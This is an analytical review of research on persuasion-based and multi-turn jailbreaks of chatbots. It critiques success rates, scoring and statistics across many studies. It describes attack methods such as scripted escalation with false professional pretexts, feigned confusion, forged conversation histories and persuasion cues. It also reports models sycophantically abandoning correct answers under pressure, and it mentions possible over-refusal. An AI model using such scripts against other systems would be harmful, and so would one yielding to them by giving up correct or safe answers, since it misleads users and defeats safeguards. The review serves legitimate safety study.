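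The paper's best-known result came from a second test, in which the method succeeded on at least 92% of 50 requests against each of Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But Zeng and colleagues defined one trial as a run through all 40 techniques, stopping at the first success, and they allowed up to ten trials. The attacker could therefore send as many as 400 messages per request. If each message had an independent 0.63% chance of success, at least one of 400 would succeed 92% of the time. The result shows what a patient attacker with an automatic rewriter could extract, but it is very weak evidence of how persuasive a typical message was.

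The test also included no neutral rewrites to compare with the persuasive ones, and many of the persuasive rewrites contained a pretext. One of the paper's examples presents a harmful request as coming from a forensic expert who wants to prevent that harm, so its success can't be attributed to pressure alone.

Scoring is another reason for caution. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) found that the usual scoring methods greatly overstated the success of jailbreaks compared with human judgement, partly because jailbreaks that got past a model's safety training tended to make its answers worse. Zeng and colleagues were stricter than most, counting only replies given the top score on a five-point harmfulness scale, but a language model assigned that score.

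Their results don't show a simple trend across models. They argued that more capable models might be easier to persuade because such models understand persuasion better, and pointed out that GPT-4 complied sooner than GPT-3.5. After three trials, though, the success rates were 88% for GPT-4 and 86% for GPT-3.5, a difference of one request out of 50. The difference between companies was far larger. Three trials of all 40 techniques produced no successes against Claude 1 or Claude 2. The other attacks in the comparison succeeded at most 4% of the time on Claude, so these models seem to have been hard to jailbreak by any of the methods.

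### Requests that chatbots almost always refuse

The 2026 Wharton experiment excluded substances that the models always refused to discuss. At the 35% baseline, the models already gave at least part of the answer in about one conversation in three. A cue that changes the response to such borderline requests may have little effect on a request that a chatbot refuses 999 times in 1,000. Even if the odds ratio of 1.93 held for every request, which nobody has shown, it would raise a 1% compliance rate only to 1.9%.

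In some of the 2025 results, authority cues raised compliance with the lidocaine request from 4.7% to 95.2%, and unity cues raised compliance with the insult request from 2.1% to 46.5%. A low rate under one neutral wording doesn't establish a firm refusal, so these increases don't show that persuasion cues can overcome one. GPT-4o mini explained the lidocaine synthesis 99.9% of the time under another neutral wording, so its reluctance was already fragile. A better test would use requests that a chatbot refuses however the user phrases them.

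In *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks*, Alizadeh Noughabi, Serbanescu and colleagues (2025) took 520 harmful requests from the public AdvBench set and had a language model without safety training rewrite each one in seven ways, one for each of Cialdini's principles of persuasion. They counted a success if any of the seven versions worked, and compared this with a single attempt at the original request. The fair comparison is with seven attempts at the original, so the last column of the table gives the most that seven independent attempts could achieve.

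| Model | Original request, one try | Any of seven persuasive versions | Original request, seven tries (upper limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.8% | 29.4% | 5.3% |
| Llama 2 | 1.5% | 27.7% | 10.3% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.1% | 30.4% | 13.9% |
| Vicuna | 19.4% | 71.7% | 77.9% |
| Llama 3 | 20.0% | 45.8% | 79.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.4% | 66.0% | 81.4% |

Repetition alone could explain the whole gain for the three models that complied most often with the original requests, although the true figure for seven tries may be well below the upper limit. It could not explain the whole gain for the three models that refused almost everything, and this is the best evidence that persuasive rewriting can overcome refusals that look firm, at least in small open models.

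The study by Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues is weaker evidence about cues because its rewrites changed the requests themselves. The paper's main example turns a request for a tool against government censorship into an appeal to defend online freedom, and a chatbot might be right to help with either. The replies to persuasive prompts also contained little harmful information, averaging 0.07 on Llama 2 and 0.11 on Phi-4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Like the Wharton team, the researchers found no stable ranking of the principles. Authority was the most effective principle for Phi-4 and the least effective for Llama 3.

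More recent models resist this kind of rewriting much better when the request is clearly harmful. In *The Trojan Knowledge* (2025), messages built on several of Zeng and colleagues' techniques almost never succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5, the model whose compliance rose from 6% to 66% in the Wharton experiment. The two results are compatible because the Wharton team used disguised cues and requests involving borderline substances, whereas the unsuccessful messages applied older, more obvious techniques to requests from standard sets of harmful behaviour. Trying the disguised cues on the firmly refused requests would show whether the cues or the requests made the difference, but nobody has done this yet.

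*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) provides the most relevant evidence for larger models. It tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests, using Zeng and colleagues' persuasion method and an adaptive attack called TAP. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed. The two methods' combined success rate was highest against the newest model, Claude Fable 5.1, at 8.19%, compared with 2.72% for Fable 5 and 5.76% for the older Opus 4.8. Across the whole study, adaptive attacks accounted for most successes, and the models were notably resistant to changes in how a request was framed.

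## Does one fixed script work on many chatbots?

The same five messages can succeed often on one company's chatbots and almost never on another's. When Kumarappan and Mujoo sent their scripts to seven models, the scripts about illegal activities drew a harmful answer from GPT-4o 59.4% of the time and from Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.2% of the time. Their study is the most direct published test of whether people can reuse a script. Other researchers have copied finished conversations from one model to another and reported high success rates on most of the models they tried, but a copied conversation gives an attacker help that a script does not.

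### Two patterns, seven models

The 1,500 scripts follow two patterns. For the first, GPT-5 listed 100 kinds of illegal activity, split each into ten narrower topics, and named an occupation whose members might study that kind of crime. In the first three messages of each script, the user asks harmless factual questions about the topic. In the fourth, he claims to have the occupation, and in the fifth he repeats the claim and asks for practical help with the crime. The second pattern covers 500 offensive views. The user acts confused for several messages, then asks the chatbot to write a defence of the view, supposedly to help him understand it.

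Both patterns avoid the problem with the kettle script, whose later messages stopped making sense once the chatbot had offered store credit. Almost any chatbot will answer a factual question about a crime, and an expression of confusion fits after almost any reply. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2025) observe in *TROJail* that attacks with predefined tactics tend to fail when the model's replies depart from the expected course. With these two patterns, the replies are unlikely to do so before the last message.

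Kumarappan and Mujoo sent all five messages of each script in order in one conversation, and also sent the fifth message alone in a new one. The table gives the success rate for each method and the change in percentage points.

| Model | Illegal: last message alone | Illegal: all five | Change | Offensive: last message alone | Offensive: all five | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 59.4% | +32.0 | 73.8% | 66.0% | −7.8 |
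| GPT-4o mini | 0.7% | 33.5% | +32.8 | 88.0% | 97.4% | +9.4 |
| GPT-5 | 28.9% | 43.9% | +15.0 | 78.8% | 84.6% | +5.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 11.6% | 24.1% | +12.5 | 78.8% | 68.2% | −10.6 |
| GPT-5 nano | 11.8% | 14.4% | +2.6 | 71.2% | 80.8% | +9.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.1% | 1.7% | +1.6 | 0.6% | 1.0% | +0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3% | 0.2% | −1.1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |

On illegal activities, the earlier turns helped the attacker against all five OpenAI models, although the small gain for GPT-5 nano could be due to chance. GPT-4o mini changed the most. It refused nearly everything when sent only the last message, but helped with a third of the topics when the other four messages came first.

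The earlier turns mattered less for offensive content, partly because the last message alone already worked on 71% to 88% of the topics with OpenAI's models. For GPT-4o and GPT-5 mini, the earlier turns lowered the success rate, and both drops are too large to attribute to chance. Kumarappan and Mujoo suggest that OpenAI may have trained its models differently for different kinds of harm. The script may also be responsible, because a user who keeps professing disbelief that anyone could hold a view signals that the view is objectionable.

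### What the difference measures

The change columns measure only the effect of conversation history, not of persuasion as a whole, because the last message includes the pretext even when it is sent alone. In that message, the user claims the occupation or says that the text is only for his own understanding.

A full comparison would test the bare request, the request with its pretext, and the request with both pretext and history, but Kumarappan and Mujoo left out the bare request. This hardly matters for GPT-4o mini. The request and pretext together succeeded on seven illegal topics out of 1,000, so the pretext had almost no effect without the history. GPT-5's results are harder to interpret. It gave a harmful answer to 28.9% of the last messages with no history. The claimed occupation may have made the difference, or GPT-5 may have been willing to answer those questions for anyone. The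 omission also affects their proposed defence, which is to judge the last message by itself, since many of the last messages succeeded on GPT-5 without the history.

The history contains the chatbot's own helpful answers, a run of messages on one topic and, in the illegal scripts, an extra statement of the claimed occupation. Kumarappan and Mujoo describe the whole as foot-in-the-door, the willingness to grant a larger request after a smaller one. They didn't test a neutral conversation of the same length, so this is only one possible explanation for the history's effect. Repetition of the topic is an unlikely explanation, because the models in their preliminary tests refused more when the sensitive topic was mentioned more often.

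Three teams tested the same version of GPT-5 mini and found that earlier turns could have opposite effects. Jordan put one harmless factual question before a request for a negative opinion, and compliance fell from 46.0% to 11.5%. In the illegal scripts, three harmless questions and a claimed occupation doubled the success rate. Meincke and colleagues used an earlier turn in which the model had apparently granted an easier request, and Jordan calculates that this raised the share of non-refusals from 32.7% to 65.8%. The requests differed as well as the histories, so nobody can say which reversed the effect. But GPT-5 mini clearly has no fixed tendency to comply more or less as a conversation goes on.

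Percentage points also make the effect on Claude 3 Haiku look smaller than it is. The last message alone succeeded on one illegal topic in 1,000, and the full script succeeded on 17. The odds of success therefore rose roughly 17-fold, compared with fourfold for GPT-4o. The exact multiple is unreliable because it rests on a single success, but an increase from one to 17 is very unlikely to be due to chance. The conversation history weakened Claude's refusals too, but they were so firm to begin with that few gave way.

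### How far to trust the percentages

Kumarappan and Mujoo report an average success rate of 65.45% for GPT-4o mini. This is the mean of its rates on illegal activities (33.5%) and offensive content (97.4%), so the 500 offensive-content scripts count as much as the 1,000 illegal-activity scripts. GPT-4o mini gave harmful answers to 335 illegal-activity scripts and 487 offensive-content scripts, or 54.8% of all 1,500.

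The ranking of the three weakest models reverses depending on how the results are weighted. By the published averages, GPT-4o mini is the most vulnerable, followed by GPT-5 (64.25%) and GPT-4o (62.7%). Counted over all the scripts, GPT-4o is the most vulnerable (61.6%), followed by GPT-5 (57.5%) and GPT-4o mini. Neither order is the correct one, because the researchers chose how many topics of each kind to include, so it is better to look at the results for the two kinds of content separately.

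The judge model was Gemini 1.5 Flash. To check it, two researchers graded a sample of replies by the same rules, and the judge agreed with them on 98.0%. It wrongly flagged four replies as harmful and missed two harmful ones. Six errors at 98.0% agreement imply a sample of about 300 replies, and the published precision (0.89) and recall (0.94) imply that about 34 of those were harmful. That is 11% of the sample, whereas about 31% of all replies in the experiment counted as successful attacks. Refusals, which are usually easier to grade, therefore seem to have been overrepresented in the sample.

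A more serious problem is that the check tested only whether the judge applied its rules correctly, not whether the rules were sensible. For illegal activities, any concrete detail counted as a success. In one published example, GPT-4o mini explains that burglars look for unlocked doors and wear gloves, which a reader could learn from a crime-prevention leaflet. For offensive content, quotation marks or a pair of asterisks counted as a sign that the chatbot had written the requested article. Chatbots use asterisks to make text bold, so a refusal that explained its reasons under bold headings might have counted as a success. Kumarappan and Mujoo concede that this rule could inflate the rates, but they reviewed replies by hand and saw no material effect on the overall trends.

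Even when an attack seeking offensive content is correctly graded as a success, the response may not be much of a safety failure. In another published example, GPT-5 opens its essay by labelling it as fiction and not an endorsement. The rates of 66% to 97% on OpenAI's models mostly measure how often the models write such essays, and some readers would consider these acceptable.

The 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o mini's 33.5% runs from 30.6% to 36.5%, but it covers only the uncertainty from the choice of topics, because all 1,000 scripts share a pattern. The experiment tested only two of the many possible patterns. Kumarappan and Mujoo had also tuned both beforehand, and an untuned script would probably do worse. The tuning makes the results for Claude and Gemini more impressive, since patterns selected for their effectiveness still failed on those models.

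The experiment also leaves out most of what people would call pressure. Its scripts rely on claimed roles and feigned confusion, and none of them uses deadlines, pleading or guilt. It therefore gives little evidence about whether the customer with the kettle would succeed.

### Why did two of the models resist?

In several of Kumarappan and Mujoo's tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google's service returned a notice that it had blocked the request before the model had written any text. It was fair to count these as refusals, because the user got nothing. Kumarappan and Mujoo credit the model with a "deeply integrated" safety architecture that judges a harmful request on its merits, but a filter is a simpler explanation for these cases. Someone using the same model without the filter might get a different result.

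The comparison between companies also relies on one model each from Anthropic and Google, against five from OpenAI. Age doesn't explain the gap, because whatever made Claude 3 Haiku resistant was already available when OpenAI trained the models that did worse. Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest of the seven, came out in March 2024, about a year and a half before GPT-5.

Resistance to the script may come with refusing too much, but the experiment included no harmless requests to check this. In the published example, Claude 3 Haiku declined to explain how people commit petty theft and offered to discuss trends, social effects and policy instead. A real criminologist might find that answer irritating. A score near zero on two fixed patterns also doesn't mean that Gemini 2.5 Flash would resist an attacker who adapts.

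The result still needs independent confirmation. *Evaluating and Mitigating Contextual Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, a second workshop paper from 2025, reports the same weakness in OpenAI's models. But Kumarappan and Mujoo wrote that paper too, and it also describes 1,500 generated scenarios, apparently the same ones.

### Copying a conversation to another model

In most research on transfer, researchers insert a finished conversation with one model, including that model's replies, into a second model's conversation history, rather than sending the second model a list of messages and letting it reply.

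*Foot-In-The-Door* (Weng, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether conversations made on one model also work on others, using an attack that starts from a harmless request and escalates through 12 levels. The attack adapts when it first runs, changing course whenever the model refuses, but the finished conversation is fixed text that anyone can reuse. The team made conversations on two source models, using the 100 harmful requests in the public JailbreakBench set, and applied them to other models. Conversations from Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 76% of the time on Mistral 7B, 74% on Qwen2 7B and 70% on GPT-4o mini. Conversations from GPT-4o mini succeeded 85% of the time on Mistral 7B and 64% on Qwen1.5 7B.

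When the team ran the whole attack afresh on these models, it succeeded 94% to 96% of the time. Copying a script therefore lowered the success rate by 11 to 30 percentage points. Part of that drop may be because the fresh attack had three attempts at each request.

These rates are much higher than most of those for the illegal scripts, but they measure how the target responds to a copied conversation rather than to a script. When a user sends a script, the chatbot writes its own replies, and if it refuses the third message, the refusal stays in the history. A copied conversation contains no such refusals, because the attack deletes refused messages as it goes along. The target also reads the copied conversation as a record of its own behaviour, although it never gave those answers. In the conversations that Weng and colleagues collected, the replies averaged 2.3 on a five-point scale of harmfulness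 at the first level and 4.2 at the twelfth.

The customer with the kettle would be in the same position if he could take a transcript of another shop's chatbot agreeing to a late refund and insert it into his chat as if this shop's chatbot had said it. He can't do that in a shop's chat window, because forging the chatbot's replies requires developer access.

Hao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, tested how well a forged conversation history can jailbreak a chatbot. They created harmful conversations on Qwen1.5 72B, chosen as the easiest of eight models to jailbreak, and placed them in the histories of seven other models, including GPT-4o and three versions of Llama 3. The same harmful questions succeeded 0% to 2% of the time when sent on their own. Success rose to between 78% and 98% when the models received the copied history and one standard closing message. The grading was fairly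 strict, since a reply had to satisfy two automated judges and at least three of five human specialists.

But the attackers could try up to six histories per request, so the success rate of a single history must be lower. Six independent tries with a 39% chance each would give a combined rate of 95%. Even 39% is far above 2%, and the target did more than repeat the copied replies. Its answers scored slightly higher for harmfulness than the histories did, and their wording was only moderately similar.

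When Hao and colleagues repeated the test with histories they had produced using two other jailbreak methods, success dropped to between 15% and 22% with one method and between 30% and 68% with the other. They attribute the drop to these histories being obviously harmful, and argue that a model will break with its apparent past behaviour when it can recognise the harm.

The first stage of their method is a fixed script of four user messages, written in advance and sent live to Qwen1.5 72B whatever the model replies. With up to six versions per request, the script produced a harmful conversation for every request in both test sets. When the researchers packed the content of all four messages into one, the rate fell to 72.1% on the larger set and 67% on the smaller. Spreading the script over several turns therefore helped, at least on this model, which they had selected because it was easy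 to attack. They did not test the same four messages live on GPT-4o and the other targets, which would show how much of the 78% to 98% success rates depends on forging the model's replies.

### Do persuasive conversations transfer?

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PsychJail*, come closest to testing transfer with persuasion in the narrower sense. They trained an attacker to choose among 40 persuasion techniques over up to five turns, adapting to each reply. They then replayed the successful conversations from each of four small open models, unchanged, on the other three. Conversations from Gemma 2 9B succeeded 67% of the time on the other models, compared with 61% for Llama 3.1 8B, 55% for Qwen2.5 7B and 41% for Mistral 7B.

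These figures are inflated because every replayed conversation had already succeeded on the first model. If the requests that failed on that model also count as failures, the best rate drops from 67% to about 54%. Between two-thirds and five-sixths of the original successes came with the attacker's first message, so the experiment mostly tested whether a single persuasive message transfers and reveals little about long conversations. It is also unclear from the team's description whether the new model wrote its own replies or received the old ones.

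The trained attacker did better when it could respond to the new model. On models it had not trained against, it succeeded 57% to 85% of the time on average, depending on which model it had learned from. Fixing the text in advance evidently makes even a skilled attacker less successful.

One reason may be that different techniques worked on different models. Llama 3.1 8B complied on 53% of turns that used a logical appeal but only 2% of turns that appealed to shared values. Techniques based on commitment and relationships accounted for 7.8% of the successes on Mistral 7B, at least three times their share on any other model. Storytelling worked fairly well on several models, so a script built around a story might work on more of them than one built around a favour. Feng and colleagues don't treat these rates as causal, because the attacker chose when to use each technique and may have saved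 some for the hardest requests.

Feng and colleagues and Weng and colleagues noticed that attacks developed on a more resistant model transferred better. This makes sense if an attack on a weak model can exploit some peculiarity of that model, while an attack on a resistant one needs something more general. By that reasoning, a script should transfer best if it is written against the most resistant chatbot available. But Hao and colleagues deliberately used the weakest source model they could find and reported the highest transfer rates of the three teams, so this can't be a strict rule. Their forged histories and repeated tries may have made up for the choice of source.

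Like other published success rates, these percentages can't be ranked against one another, and the targets were mostly small or old models. For rough comparison, *SoK* (2026), a survey that compares many kinds of jailbreak, reports a best average transfer rate of about 43%, for an attack that exploits a model's tendency to continue from a given opening. A stricter judge might also lower the transfer rates of the copied conversations.

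### Reuse on newer models

The seven-model experiment includes two pairs of OpenAI models from successive generations, and in both pairs the conversation history had less effect on the newer model. On illegal activities, the history added 32 points for GPT-4o and 15 for GPT-5. For the mini versions, the gain fell from 33 points to 12.5.

A smaller gain from the script does not mean that the newer models are safer. GPT-5 mini answered the last message alone 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.7% for GPT-4o mini, so the gain shrank partly because the starting point was higher. On offensive content, the full script worked better on GPT-5 (84.6%) than on GPT-4o (66.0%).

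All seven models are out of date, and no one appears to have published a rerun of the scripts on models from 2026. Kumarappan and Mujoo withheld their 1,500 scripts to prevent misuse, which makes an exact rerun harder for outsiders.

The closest substitute is Jordan's door-in-the-face script. Its requests for opinions are mild, but the same user messages were sent live to nine models, so it can test whether one script works across models. The table shows compliance with the small request in three situations.

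| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless question | After the larger request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
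| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% |

The larger request raised compliance on four models and lowered it on three. For GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, the change is too small to distinguish from chance. Neither a model's company nor its size reliably predicts the result. Four of the five Claude models became more compliant, but Haiku 4.5 became less so, and compliance rose less on Opus 4.8 than on the older Opus 4.5. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro complied about equally often when asked directly, but the script moved them in opposite directions, so an attacker could not have predicted the direction from how often a model refuses.

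The models that became less compliant don't seem to have recognized the tactic, since none of the 5,400 replies to the script mentions persuasion. To look for the cause, Jordan put a refused request on an unrelated topic before the small one. All nine models complied with the small request more often after a related large request than after an unrelated one, by between 0.7 and 22.8 points, although the smallest of these differences could be chance. Retreating from a related request therefore seems to help a little on every model. Models differ, however, in how they behave after a refusal. An unrelated refusal made Opus 5 more willing to grant the next request and Haiku 4.5 much less willing. On the three models where the script clearly backfired, reluctance after a refusal outweighed the benefit of the retreat.

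The script also didn't work on a different kind of request. In a second test, Jordan used requests from public test sets that six of the models sometimes refused. Most asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. No model became significantly more compliant, and Opus 5's compliance, which had risen 36.5 points on the opinion requests, fell 13.3 points. Jordan excluded plainly harmful requests from the experiment.

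Companies can also change a model without changing its name. Of the nine models, only GPT-5 mini was a fixed version. The other eight names refer to whatever version the company is currently running, so a script that worked in August 2026, when Jordan collected the conversations, may get a different answer from a chatbot with the same name today.

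## Do urgency, authority and emotional pressure add anything in a longer conversation?

Pressure seems to add little once a user is already repeating a demand. In multi-turn tests, appeals to authority help somewhat on some models and not at all on others. Adding an emotional appeal often makes a demand less effective. Urgency is harder to judge because researchers have either left it out or mixed it with other cues.

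If the customer with the kettle gets his money, the pressure may have worked, or he may have succeeded just by asking repeatedly. Comparing him with a customer who asks as often but applies no pressure would separate the two effects.

### Insisting on a wrong answer

*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison with multiple-choice questions. Its test, DuET-PD, contains 1,300 questions about academic and professional knowledge and 946 about safety. When a model answers correctly, the user insists on a particular wrong option in three successive messages. In the plain version, each message only asserts that this option is correct. Each of six other versions adds an appeal to evidence, logic, experts, official bodies, positive emotion, or negative emotion such as fear or guilt.

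Language models wrote nearly all the appeals in advance, so the user's side of the conversation was fixed, as in a persuasion script. After each message, the researchers asked the original question again but kept this check out of the conversation history so it couldn't influence later turns. They set aside half of the questions for training a defence and tested nine models on the other 1,122.

The table gives the share of all questions that each model answered correctly before the first message and after the third, averaged over the seven versions.

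| Model | Knowledge, before | Knowledge, after | Safety, before | Safety, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.9% | 27.3% | 85.2% | 74.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 43.1% | 12.4% | 75.2% | 56.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 41.5% | 5.9% | 74.6% | 54.8% |
| Qwen2 7B | 40.0% | 12.9% | 54.5% | 30.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.7% | 4.1% | 69.9% | 17.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.4% | 1.3% | 72.0% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36.5% | 1.8% | 75.4% | 14.7% |
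| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 31.5% | 5.3% | 71.8% | 24.1% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 24.2% | 6.4% | 54.7% | 29.8% |

Every model lost accuracy on both kinds of question. GPT-4o was the most resistant, but it still changed 51% of its correct answers to knowledge questions. The first message changed more answers than any later one.

The next table gives the results by technique, which show how much of this was due to the appeals. Each figure is the share of initially correct answers that the models had abandoned after three messages.

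| What each message added | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Seven open models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain repetition) | 32.2% | 76.0% |
| Evidence | 40.9% | 74.0% |
| Logic | 40.3% | 73.4% |
| Official bodies | 40.2% | 76.0% |
| Experts | 38.3% | 74.6% |
| Negative emotion | 34.7% | 65.9% |
| Positive emotion | 34.1% | 65.8% |

On the two OpenAI models, citing an official body raised the rate 8 points above plain repetition, so repetition alone accounts for about four-fifths of the authority messages' effect. Each figure for these models is based on roughly 1,400 initially correct answers, so the 8-point gain is far too large to be chance, but the gains of about 2 points from emotional appeals could be. On the open models, authority added nothing, and emotional appeals worked about 10 points worse than plain repetition. Tan and colleagues suggest that small models have trouble processing elaborate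 appeals.

Even the 8 points may reflect the presence of an argument rather than deference to authority, because an appeal to an official body usually includes a supporting claim, and evidence and logic worked just as well. The appeals also made the messages longer, and the test had no version padded with neutral text. The plain version isn't neutral, because it tells the model that its answer is wrong. Some models might have changed a few answers if the user had just asked again.

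The same appeals also helped when the user was right. If the OpenAI models first gave a wrong answer, simply repeating the correct one persuaded them 78.1% of the time, and citing an official body raised this to 84.2%. A model trained to ignore such appeals might therefore become worse at accepting corrections.

The safety results measure how often a model abandons a correct multiple-choice answer, which is different from a jailbreak rate. A typical safety question asks how to do something dangerous and offers some dangerous options and a safe one. A model that switches to a dangerous option has endorsed something bad but given the user no new information, because the text was already in the question. The same model might still refuse to write dangerous instructions under pressure. Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 94% of its correct safety answers, but that doesn't mean three messages would get harmful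 help from it 94% of the time.

### Newer models and longer conversations

*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on eight much newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning switched off. The 200 questions ranged from plain facts and logic puzzles to contested policies and personal decisions. The user first asked the question neutrally, then pushed one answer three times, more directly each time. Twelve versions of the conversation added a passage before each push, such as an appeal to authority or an expression of despair, and a thirteenth had no added passages.

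The models ended up adopting the pushed answer in 15.0% of conversations with plain repetition, 12.9% with a fallacious argument (the group that includes authority) and 13.2% with emotion. When Yang and colleagues compared results for the same model and question, fallacies lowered adoption by 3.6 percentage points and emotion by 3.2, and both drops are too large to be due to chance.

The type of task mattered far more than the type of pressure the user applied. The models gave way on 1.3% of easily checked facts and endorsed 77.0% of personal choices. In a statistical model of all the results, leaving out the type of task worsened the fit more than 50 times as much as leaving out the type of pressure.

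Emotion did have a large effect in one case, but it made the model less supportive of what the user wanted to do. When the user's mood turned from joy to despair, Claude Sonnet 5's endorsement of personal choices fell from 85% to 30% in a single turn. Perhaps the emotion served as relevant information, since a user's distress may be a good reason not to encourage a risky decision.

Most models that gave way did so early, with 84% of the answers they held at the end first appearing after the first push. Attacks seeking prohibited content can follow the same pattern. In *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* (2026), where the attacker adapts, the share of conversations that had produced the requested essay rose from 6% after one turn to 26% after three, but only by about 2 more points after five. If a script's strongest appeal comes in the fifth message, the conversations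 that haven't changed by then may be the least likely to change.

*AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) repeated the same pressure on GPT-4o for ten turns after the model had made a correct medical decision. The model was slower to change its decision here, usually first doing so between the fourth and sixth turns. Disagreement alone changed the decision in 22.7% of cases, though the change usually did not last. When the user claimed to be a physician, the rate was below 10%, even though professional status had strengthened the pressure in single messages. An authority cue that works in a single message may therefore not work over a whole conversation.

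Naming a source can even weaken a claim. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), a wrong answer with no speaker attached swayed a model 91.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for a wrong answer from one named speaker.

### Removing cues from a jailbreak

All of these experiments except the one on essays measure whether a model changes its answer or decision. In *Before the Script, Set the Stage*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead tested cues on harmful requests. Their attack, BLUEPRINT, uses an automated search to combine 18 cues over up to four turns and gives the user a consistent background story. They ran it on GLM-4.7, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with 80 requests from HarmBench, then reran it with one group of cues removed at a time.

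| What they removed | Successes out of 80 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 75.0% |
| Legitimacy cues, including authority and social proof | 62 | 77.5% |
| Pressure cues, including urgency and fear of loss | 57 | 71.2% |
| Relationship cues, including warmth and returning favours | 57 | 71.2% |
| The background story | 55 | 68.8% |
| The promise of a benefit | 46 | 57.5% |
| Cues that make the task concrete | 45 | 56.2% |

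Without the pressure cues, the attack succeeded on three fewer requests out of 80, and without the legitimacy cues it succeeded on two more. Chance could easily produce differences this small. The standard error of a success rate *p* measured on *n* requests is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is 4.8 percentage points for 75% of 80 requests. If the two runs are independent, the standard error of the difference between them is about 7 points, and removing the pressure cues lowered the success rate by only 3.8. In another run on GLM-4.7, for a test of defences, the attack succeeded 70.0% of the time with no defence in place. That is 5 points below 75.0%, a larger gap than the one from removing the pressure cues.

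The experiment is also too small to show that pressure is useless. A 95% confidence interval for the effect of the pressure cues runs from a loss of about 10 points to a gain of about 18. BLUEPRINT can also replace missing cues with others, so the attack may still work after a cue is removed even if that cue has an effect when present.

Removing the concrete framing and removing the promised benefit produced the largest drops, of 15 and 14 requests, or about 2.5 and 2.4 standard errors. Either result would be fairly convincing alone, but with six removal tests, both fall just short of significance after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. A test that compared results request by request might be more sensitive.

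Concrete framing changes what the user is asking for, so it isn't a persuasion cue. A model may be more likely to treat a request as an ordinary task if it asks for a specific, limited piece of work than if it is vague, even when the subject is the same. The promised benefit is a persuasion cue, so some kinds of persuasion may affect GLM-4.7 even though the test found no effect of urgency or authority.

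### The same cue can accompany success and failure

Promising a benefit may not work on other models. Chen and colleagues also compared conversations that did and didn't use a group of cues at a given turn. On GLM-4.7, conversations that promised a benefit early on were 13 points more likely to succeed eventually. On GPT-5.1 they were 15 points less likely, and on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, 41 points less likely.

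As in Feng and colleagues' experiment, these figures are only correlations, because the attack chose its own cues and may have used some mostly on difficult requests. The requests clearly differed in difficulty, since on all three models the conversations that eventually succeeded drew more compliant replies at the first turn, whichever group of cues they opened with. Later turns are even harder to interpret, because the attack stops when it succeeds, so only conversations that have not yet succeeded reach them.

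GLM-4.7's results show how misleading the correlations can be. Conversations that used legitimacy cues at the third turn were 37 points more likely to succeed, yet the attack did no worse when Chen and colleagues removed all legitimacy cues. Pressure cues at the fourth turn were associated with a 32-point higher success rate, but removing all pressure cues made no clear difference. Someone who read only the successful conversations would probably conclude that authority and urgency were decisive.

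### Persuading a shop assistant

*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests persuasion on a shop's chatbot that can look up orders, issue refunds and change account details. A language model plays a customer who wants something the shop's policy forbids. The customer can't see the policy and adapts to the chatbot's replies, so this is not a test of fixed scripts. But the customer adapts under every set of instructions, so comparing results between them can still indicate what the persuasion tactics add.

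The table gives averages over six models, each tested on 153 tasks.

| Customer's instructions | User messages per conversation | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Persist, with no prescribed tactics | 4.5 | 20.5% |
| Use a general persuasion technique | 4.1 | 21.0% |
| Escalate gradually | 5.2 | 20.3% |
| Use foot-in-the-door | 6.5 | 25.2% |
| Follow a story and a series of tactics written for the task | 8.7 | 39.3% |

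The general persuasion technique added only half a point to what a persistent customer achieved with no prescribed tactics. The effect ranged from a 4-point fall on DeepSeek V3.2 to an 8-point rise on Mistral Large 3. The comparison doesn't directly test urgency, authority or emotion, because the technique was a logical appeal, which the researchers chose as the strongest in Zeng and colleagues' list. The customer with no prescribed tactics was also free to plead or claim authority. The result therefore shows that a capable language model gains little from being told to persuade, but persuasion itself may still have an effect.

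The tailored instructions worked better on all six models. Their tactics include urgency, claims of authority and claims that another employee has already approved the request. They also include a detailed pretext and suggestions for getting round the rules, and they keep the customer asking over nearly twice as many messages. Hashemi Rad and colleagues argue that length doesn't explain the gain, because gradual escalation produced longer conversations than the general technique without succeeding more often. That is a reasonable argument against length alone, but no version of the test removed the pressure while keeping the pretext and the extra requests, so the results don't separate the effect of the pressure from the effects of the other two.

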